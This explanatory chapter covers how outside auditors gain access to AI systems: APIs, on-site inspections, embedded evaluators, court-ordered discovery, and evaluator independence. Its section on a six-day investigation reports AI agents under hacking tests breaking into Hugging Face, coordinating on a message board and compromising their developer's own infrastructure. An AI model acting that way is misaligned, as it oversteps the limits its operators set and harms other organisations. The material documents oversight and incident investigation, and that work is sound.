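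Distillation is harder to prevent than the attack by Carlini and colleagues because it requires only ordinary replies. The owner can remove word probabilities from its API but not the replies themselves, so it has to look for suspicious patterns of use. A large audit may well look suspicious, because an auditor, like a competitor, might use a program to send millions of varied requests and save every reply. The 3 million replies from a test for rare failures could also serve as training material, so an owner might reasonably want to know who the auditor is and what will happen to the data.

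This is a weak reason to refuse an auditor the access that any customer can buy, since a competitor could buy it too. It is a better reason for caution about giving auditors access that customers don't have, such as access to unreleased models.

### Auditing the chatbot through an API

To check whether the chatbot in the example treats teenagers and adults differently, the auditor could send 100,000 messages that appear to come from teenagers and the same 100,000 with an adult's age. At the price and rate limit assumed above, sending all 200,000 messages would take about 56 hours and cost $2,000.

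But the auditor cannot learn from invented messages how often real teenagers receive harmful replies. The test might also miss protections that the website applies to accounts with a teenager's date of birth. And the auditor might lose the account before finishing, because the company's monitoring system would detect one customer claiming thousands of times to be 14 while asking about drugs and self-harm.

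To answer the original question, the company would have to build a function that searches its logs and counts harmful conversations by age group. For each of the two groups, the auditor would receive the number of harmful conversations and the total number of conversations. Nobody's conversations would leave the company, but the auditor would still have to trust the company's labelling and counting.

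If the auditor then wanted to know whether the gap was wider at night, the company would have to extend the function. It could avoid this work by letting auditors group users however they liked, but then an auditor could ask how many 15-year-olds in one village had written at three in the morning. A count of one would reveal something about a particular child. The company could refuse to report on groups of fewer than 1,000 users, but that would hide any harm that affects only a small group.

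## What can an auditor do on the owner's premises?

An owner that doesn't want to build a new API function for every question can let the auditor work on its premises. The auditor may then ask any question that can be answered from the records, including one about 15-year-olds in one village, because someone checks each result before it leaves the site. According to OpenMined, governments and corporations around the world have long managed their information this way. AI companies began using on-site access for prominent outside investigations in 2026.

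### The research data centers

The US government runs Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where outside researchers can study confidential records about people and businesses. In OpenMined's account, a researcher goes through five steps:

1. The researcher passes a background check and receives special sworn status, which brings a legal duty to keep the records confidential.
2. The researcher enters a secure building without a phone, laptop or any other electronics.
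3. The researcher analyses the records on a secure computer.
4. The researcher submits the analysis code to an employee of the center and goes home without the results.
5. If the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends the researcher the output.

The researcher can try almost any analysis but can take home only results that an employee has approved. The employee would probably approve a table of average incomes by state, but would reject one with a row for the only dentist in a small county, because it would reveal that dentist's income.

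Getting a project approved commonly takes months, and every later change requires another review. If each review takes two weeks, a researcher who needs four because each answer raises a new question will wait eight weeks for work that might take two days with the data on a laptop. The researcher also has to travel to the center, which OpenMined notes is unnecessary with an API.

The procedure also excludes researchers who live far from a center, can't pay for repeated trips or fail the background check. Foreign researchers have generally qualified only if they had lived in the United States for three of the previous five years. Projects that use the Census Bureau's own data must also benefit the bureau's programmes. An AI company that copied this rule could turn away any audit that was useful only to other people.

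A more important difference between an AI company and a data center is that the company's reviewer would work for the organisation under examination. At a data center, the employee who reviews a study of household incomes is protecting the households, and the agency usually has little to lose from the finding. If an AI company's reviewer refused to release a result, the refusal might protect users, or it might protect the company from embarrassment.

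### What the locked room protects

If the files stay in a locked room on the owner's premises, the auditor can't keep a copy but can still remember what was in them.

When auditors work on the owner's premises, the owner also doesn't have to rely on their computer security. Evaluators who work from their own offices have to protect the owner's information themselves. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its replies. Attackers do target such organisations. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as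 near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

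About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. This was therefore an incident investigation, not a routine product audit.

| Part of the access | What the researchers had | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits | The original plan was two days |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | Everything else was out of scope |
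| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |
| Computing | About $400,000 in free API credits for GPT-5.6 Sol | They could not query the research model |
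| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms of the work | OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

The narrow scope probably helped OpenAI to admit the auditors quickly. They reached an agreement on 29 July, and the first visit began that evening. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had published as a model for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. But the agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, so readers could not learn from the answers whether the next model would do the same thing. OpenAI also chose the period covered, which ended on 13 July, although the agents compromised parts of its own infrastructure after that date.

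The researchers couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the outside researchers could only read what the agents had done. They couldn't change one instruction and rerun an agent to see whether it still joined the attack.

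### How far the extra visits helped

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they had already seen. These came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding.

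A short visit can easily mislead, as one of the researchers' corrections shows. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the researchers took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. A report based on the original two days might have misdescribed one of the main organisers.

Since they couldn't search OpenAI's systems, the researchers also needed a way to tell whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Even if they had found all 100 messages, up to 3% of the total could still have been missing from the transcripts, by the 3/n rule. Both the messages and the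 transcripts came from OpenAI, so the check was better at catching a careless omission than a coordinated one. The researchers noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and OpenAI attested that there was none. But most of the transcripts seemed to lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had reset.

A larger set of records brought a different problem, because nobody could read it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If a token averages three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, one million tokens take

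1,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

In six days, three people reading ten hours a day could finish three transcripts of that length, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. It also let them use the model without its cybersecurity filters, which had at first hindered work on transcripts full of hacking.

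This made the investigation possible, but it meant that the researchers relied on the owner's model to examine the owner's incident. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on that same model. Wijk and colleagues report that their AI assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left out a large amount of data from a draft chart. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers saw no deliberate lying but weren't confident that they would have detected it.

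An auditor could compare the results with those of another company's model, but sending that model the transcripts would expose them to a competitor. Running a model with published weights on the owner's machines would avoid this, but the owner would have to provide the hardware and the auditor would have to accept a somewhat weaker assistant.

### The researchers' own verdict

Wijk and colleagues thank OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming during a busy period, and write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. METR took no payment apart from the credits. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction. OpenAI also limited how many extracts from the agents' reasoning they could print word for word. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100, while the public one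 has at most 30 and paraphrases others.

In a footnote, they add that they were aware that being too hard on OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This concern affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

Few auditors admit this in print, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. It also implies that a more critical version could have existed, without showing where it would have differed. The report's praise calls for caution too. OpenAI did provide over a thousand transcripts and triple the planned time, but the judgment that this access was good enough is an opinion from people who hope OpenAI and its rivals will invite them again. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited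 back.

### Embedded evaluation

A visit of two days, or even six, is better suited to investigating a past event than to finding out how a company behaves from week to week. Embedded evaluators stay longer and have nearly the same access as staff.

*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, led by its AI business Faculty, would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for blind spots. Accenture's work would include attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

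The two companies each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026). But Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still open. No standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The announcement is therefore evidence of what Anthropic intended to allow, but not much evidence of what an evaluator can find out in practice. Accenture's independence is also open to question. Anthropic is paying it, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out, and the two firms were already business partners. Under a deal announced in December 2025, about 30,000 Accenture staff were due to receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

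In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could see that material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

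On 5 November, METR published its first assessment from this work, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for just over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and had access to internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The staff time comes to nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI, where three people worked for six days.

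METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Nobody could work out AI's share by sending a model messages or examining its weights, because it depends on how the company's staff work. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, and it called its judgment about AI's share substantially uncertain. More access had let METR address the question, but the evidence inside the company was ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

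Those redactions covered more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, but the public could check only part of its reasoning. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team can't easily repeat a review that drew on eleven weeks of meetings and internal data.

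### When a court orders the inspection

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted these evaluators voluntarily, but a lawsuit can force an owner to give access. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. During discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, OpenAI had to let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data. They searched it on virtual machines (separate computing environments) that OpenAI provided and controlled, so the data stayed with OpenAI, as it would have in a locked room.

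The inspectors' own work was also kept on OpenAI's machines. In a letter to the court in November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers wrote that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. On 14 November, they said, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where the newspaper's articles had gone into OpenAI's models, and had to redo the work. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspaper's side had requested.

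Unlike Wijk and colleagues, the newspaper had a court's backing, so OpenAI could not choose the question or end the inspection at will, and the inspectors did not need to keep the company's goodwill. But OpenAI still ran the computers, and the inspectors lost a large part of their work to an accident there. An auditor in the same position could ask for a protected backup, perhaps encrypted and held by a neutral party.

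A court can also order an owner to expose more than an on-site audit would. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the same case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search them itself and provide only those relevant to the newspaper's claims, which would have required the newspaper to trust OpenAI's search. Under the judge's order, lawyers could read millions of conversations that had nothing to do with journalism.

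Litigation is also a poor substitute for regular audits because someone must have a legal claim and pay for lawyers and experts. The inspection covers little beyond the dispute, so a copyright case may settle which articles a company copied without anyone checking whether its chatbot is safe.

### What inspectors see and what they miss

Auditors on the owner's premises usually see more than they need to answer their questions. To answer seven questions, Wijk and colleagues read the unedited reasoning of an unreleased model and talked to nine of the people investigating it. METR's team at Anthropic saw figures on training compute and staffing. Competitors would like both kinds of information.

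How much damage a visitor could do depends on what they can remember. Nobody can memorize billions of weights or 10 million conversations, so on-site access protects the model and the users' logs well. It is weak protection for the owner's best ideas, because a visitor can easily remember a training method that takes two sentences to describe. To protect those ideas, the owner has to depend on contracts and the visitor's honesty, or keep the visitor out of certain meetings.

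Supervising the auditor reduces the risk to the owner but can also weaken the audit. An owner that records which files the auditor opens can work out what the auditor suspects. Employees may be less frank if a manager is sitting beside them. The owner also usually knows when the auditor is coming, which leaves time to prepare the staff and tidy the records.

Short visits limit an audit even when the owner behaves perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 20,000 internal documents about a model, and 20 of them reveal a serious problem. An auditor who reads *n* documents at random has a chance of seeing at least one of the 20 of about

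1 − (1 − n ÷ 20,000)²⁰

A small team on a short visit might read 300 documents, which gives a chance of about 26%. A team with nearly eight times as many working days might read 2,300, which would raise the chance to about 91%. A good index, or an employee who tells the auditor where to look, could raise both figures. If the company picked the 300 documents, the chance might be zero.

The length of a visit should depend on the purpose of the audit. An auditor checking one specific claim, such as how many transcripts mention a certain server, may need only a day and the right records. Looking for problems that nobody has mentioned takes much longer, and embedded evaluation should be most useful for this. Such a search also exposes the most information, since nobody can say in advance which meetings or documents will matter. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share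 their assumptions, which would weaken the audit in a way that no redaction statement would reveal.

### Auditing the chatbot on the company's premises

The auditor in the chatbot example could answer most of the original question by visiting the company for a few days. The company puts all 10 million conversations, with the users' stated ages, on a computer with no internet connection. The auditor brings a program that labels harmful replies, and the company checks it for anything malicious before installing it.

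Suppose the program flags 3,000 conversations with under-18s and 10,000 with adults. If the flags are accurate, the rates are 0.3% and 0.11%, and harmful replies are nearly three times as common for under-18s. The auditor then reads 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations from each group.

| | Under-18s | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1 million | 9 million |
| Flagged by the program | 3,000 | 10,000 |
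| Harmful among the 300 read | 180 (60%) | 255 (85%) |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 1,800 | 8,500 |
| Estimated rate | 0.18% | 0.094% |

The program had often mistaken teenagers' slang for something worse. After the correction, harmful replies are about 1.9 times as common for teenagers, close to the true ratio of 2. Reading the 600 conversations takes ten hours at one minute each. The API function described earlier would have given the auditor the company's own counts, with no way to correct them.

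The estimates are slightly low because the program also missed some harmful conversations, 200 with teenagers and 500 with adults. The auditor would have trouble finding these on a short visit. Only about one in 5,000 of the teenagers' unflagged conversations is harmful, so the auditor would have to read for about 83 hours to expect to find one. Starting with conversations that the program had almost flagged would be quicker.

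The auditor also needs to know that the log is complete. Before the visit, the auditor could hold 100 conversations with the chatbot from ordinary accounts and then look for them in the log. If all 100 are there, the company has probably left out less than 3% of conversations, unless it chose which ones to leave out. A company that wanted to cheat would remove conversations with harmful replies, so the test conversations should include some of these. This check would not correct the false ages that some users gave at sign-up.

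New questions take little extra work at this stage. To see whether the gap widens at night, the auditor changes a few lines of the program and gets an answer the same day. The auditor could also look up the 15-year-olds in one village and might find only one. The reviewer who checks results before they leave the premises would refuse to release that count, but the auditor would already have seen it.

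The company then decides whether to release the two percentages. If it does, the public gets its answer and the log stays on the premises. But an outsider will have read 600 private conversations, 300 of them with users under 18, and the company's users probably won't know.

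## What happens when access depends on trust and contracts?

An owner can also use trust-based access, sending its records to the auditor's own computer in return for promises about what the auditor will do with them. The auditor can then work without travelling and without a reviewer checking each result. Owners also rely on trust with embedded evaluators, who can remember what they read.

### Who has to trust whom

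| Arrangement | How it works | Who must trust whom | What happens if someone breaks the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The owner checks an auditor's identity, record and employer before sharing anything | The owner trusts the auditor | The owner can turn the auditor away next time, but can't recover the material |
| Non-disclosure agreement | The auditor promises in a contract to keep the material secret | The owner trusts the auditor to obey, and the auditor trusts the owner not to use the contract to suppress findings | The owner can sue for damages, or the auditor may have to fight in court to publish |
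| Researcher programme | Researchers apply, and the owner gives everyone it approves the same material | The owner trusts every member, and the members trust the owner to supply complete data | One member can leak everything, or one error by the owner can spoil every study |
| Owner-run query | The auditor sends a question or a program, and the owner runs it and returns the answer | The auditor trusts the owner's data and counting | The auditor may publish a false answer without knowing it |
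| Trusted intermediary | Several organisations give their data to a body that combines and analyses it | Every data holder and the auditor trust the intermediary | One leak exposes everyone's data |

Vetting lets an owner check an auditor's past conduct, but honest auditors can lose material too. The attackers who probed METR's systems in May 2026 didn't need help from a dishonest employee to do so.

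A non-disclosure agreement adds a penalty, but OpenMined considers such promises almost impossible to enforce. Someone who cared only about money would keep the promise if

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose a competitor offers one of the auditor's employees $200,000 for a training method. If the chance of getting caught is 10% and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, half of what the competitor is offering. Raising the penalty to $10 million would add little if the employee could never pay it. Most people wouldn't sell the secret anyway, and a professional auditor would also lose future work. But the contract gives the least protection to secrets that are valuable and hard to trace.

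The agreement also protects mainly the company that signed it. In the earlier example with invented figures, a leaked user log cost the chatbot company $50 million and its users $2 billion. The users normally wouldn't be parties to the agreement, and a small nonprofit couldn't pay either sum.

When the owner runs the auditor's queries, the material stays with the owner, so the risk shifts to the auditor. OpenMined points out that this arrangement restricts auditors' ability to produce and verify their own results. If one of the owner's employees runs the auditor's program on the wrong table, the auditor will receive a number that may look plausible.

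### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for noncommercial research and decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories could have them. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, as The Verge and Vice reported that March. Anyone could then download the weights without Meta's approval.

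Meta asked websites to remove copies of the model, but people had already passed them on. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They warned that criminals could use the model for fraud, malware and harassment.

A programme like this fails if one member breaks the rules. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, as it does with the number of audits. If each recipient had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak would be about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. The leak is therefore a strong warning about sharing weights with a large group, but a weaker one about sharing them with a single small audit team.

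It is harder to judge how much harm the leak did. Outside developers quickly built on the leaked models. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to those models, for research and commercial use, so it evidently did not think open weights were too dangerous in general.

### The missing half of Facebook's users

Owners can also let researchers down. In 2018, Facebook agreed to supply data to academics through Social Science One, a programme for studying the effects of social media on democracy. Privacy concerns delayed the main dataset until 2020. The dataset described how people had viewed and shared millions of web links, with noise added to the figures to protect individuals.

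In September 2021, the New York Times and the Washington Post reported that data Facebook had given researchers left out about half of its US users. Facebook had included only people whose activity gave a clear sign of their political leanings. A researcher who used the data to study how Americans shared false news would unknowingly have studied only the more politically engaged half. Facebook called this a technical error and apologized.

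The researchers could not see the original records, so they had no direct way to notice the gap. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with a report on widely viewed posts that Facebook had published that August. If Facebook had published less, the error might have lasted longer.

Facebook protected its users' privacy in this programme more carefully than Meta later protected LLaMA's weights. The privacy protection made the error harder for outsiders to detect, although it did not cause the error. An auditor who receives processed data therefore needs an independent figure to compare it with, even if the owner is acting in good faith.

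### Who controls what the auditor publishes

The terms of publication became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters, he also said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said its assessors should have "editorial independence".

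Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion to prevent leaks included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and the proposed ban on working at two AI companies at once.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did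 not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

The sources were anonymous, but the replies confirm part of their account. A right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. More generous terms are possible. Reuters saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

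An owner can also ask an auditor to delay publication. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). If an auditor has found a way round a safety filter, a short delay protects the public, but a veto could let the owner keep the fault secret indefinitely.

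Under a compromise for METR's work at Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic's power to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing with it. On the same day and under the same terms, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

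On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on AI's role in its research. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

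Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not making the material public, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason is a weaker argument against this request, because a confidential copy would help other developers only if it leaked. Still, each new reader adds some risk, and members of parliament might need to share the evidence with experts who could help interpret it.

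Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a further reason to publish evidence as well as conclusions. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the study of loss of control over AI is at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When a financial auditor approves a company's accounts, outsiders can look up the accounting rules behind the verdict. An AI evaluator's verdict on loss of control rests far more on personal judgment, so outsiders need the evidence to decide how much weight to give it.

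### The Forum's conditions

On 18 September, before Reuters described the negotiations, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings.
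2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
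4. Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for instance by suing them, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems not to meet the first condition, because the two firms already had a large commercial partnership. The third condition allows redactions to protect intellectual property, so it might have permitted much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report. The exception in the fifth could exclude the user log, and an auditor would then be unable to answer the question about teenagers and harmful replies.

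OpenAI's first embedded assessments are an early test of the fifth condition. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

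Two of the assessors announced the terms they accepted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access", studying whether its models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is a small concession for the owner, and it lets readers tell whether the auditor found no problem or could not investigate the question.

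In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. The pilot may grow into something broader, but if it doesn't, the assessors have no obvious way to hold OpenAI to that commitment.

### What AEF-1 requires

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of turning such conditions into fixed terms, and links to early uses of it by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks. Under the standard's main terms on independence, the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the company holds in it. A checklist covers points such as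 whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation but relies on disclosure for many other ties. This is practical in a small field, where a ban on every tie might leave few people who understand the systems. But readers can take a conflict into account only if the evaluator discloses it.

### The auditors' own ties

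In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's members are independent. He traces funding for many of the twelve organisations to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, with staff moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would trust inspectors of BP and Shell if oil investors funded them through a charity.

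His second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for gaps in AEF-1.

| What AEF-1 asks | What Bak-Coleman says it misses | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Do evaluation staff currently work for the company or a competitor? | Job offers under discussion | A member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| The same question | Recent jobs and past consulting | A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR was credited on a report that evaluated OpenAI |
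| Did the company under evaluation control the evaluator? | Control by a competitor | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI |

He does not say that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. He also argues that the standard overlooks some ties through family and friends, as well as donors' stakes in AI companies. Academic journals are often stricter about past employment. PNAS, for instance, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

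People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted his second. The standard's supporters could note that its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than the questions on its checklist. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures in its report, so readers were told about them. But the checklist answer was "No", as he says, and a reader who looked only there would have missed the job talks. Adding a question about the previous four years and any job talks would be an easy improvement. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

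His argument about funding is harder to settle. He expects the reply that certain donors have given away their stakes and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that independence also depends on how the whole structure looks to a reasonable outsider, a test he takes from METR's own policy. A financial tie does not show that anyone changed a finding, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is some evidence that it can resist pressure. But donors who profit from AI in general might not mind a report that criticizes one company, so the disagreement is weak evidence against that kind of bias.

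Personal ties raise similar doubts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The second objection would apply even to an evaluator with no social ties to the industry.

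METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which may make it easier to refuse payment from the companies it examines. Accenture's evaluators depend more directly on Anthropic's money. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, AI companies could pay into a common fund while somebody else chose the auditors. That would weaken the link between an auditor's findings and its income, but each company would still control access to its own systems.

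### How trust narrows an audit

An owner that wants auditors with a known record, secure offices and lawyers will mostly admit established organisations. A local newspaper or a parents' group has little chance of getting access, even if it knows of harms that professional evaluators have overlooked. At a workshop summarised by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argued that outside evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that evaluate themselves. That breadth depends on owners admitting different kinds of outsiders.

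If ten auditors work independently and in different ways, and each has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they all trained in the same place and use the same tests, they may all miss it, and the chance could be little better than 20%. The Forum's second condition would help, provided that the organisations think differently.

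Trust also affects which questions the auditors ask. OpenAI's pilot focuses on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so an auditor interested in copied books or teenagers' conversations would have to get access some other way. Transluce has studied how models respond to users with mental health problems, so an assessor may well care about a subject that its contract leaves out.

Auditors know that an owner may not renew their contract, and this can discourage awkward questions even if the owner never refuses one. The researchers who investigated OpenAI's hacking incident admitted that such concerns had influenced some of their drafting. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from shaping an evaluation. The owner loses some of this influence where a law lets a regulator vet researchers.

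Signing a non-disclosure agreement can leave an auditor less free to publish than an outsider who has signed nothing. If an auditor sees a confidential test result and later finds the same fault through the public chatbot, the owner may claim that the auditor got the idea from the confidential result. The auditor would need careful records to prove otherwise, and may decide not to publish.

### When other organisations hold the evidence

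An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot affects people often needs records that the chatbot's owner doesn't have. To find out whether teenagers who use a chatbot late at night miss more school, for example, the auditor must combine the company's logs with attendance records. To find out whether they become ill, the auditor also needs clinic records. The schools and clinics may have no right to give their records to the company, and the company won't want to give them its logs.

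The organizations that hold the data could all send it to a trusted intermediary, which would match the records that belong to the same person, remove the names, run the analysis and release only overall figures. Matching requires names or another shared identifier, so at that stage the intermediary holds more sensitive information than any single supplier did. For example, it could see both a school's record that a girl was absent and what she wrote to a chatbot the night before.

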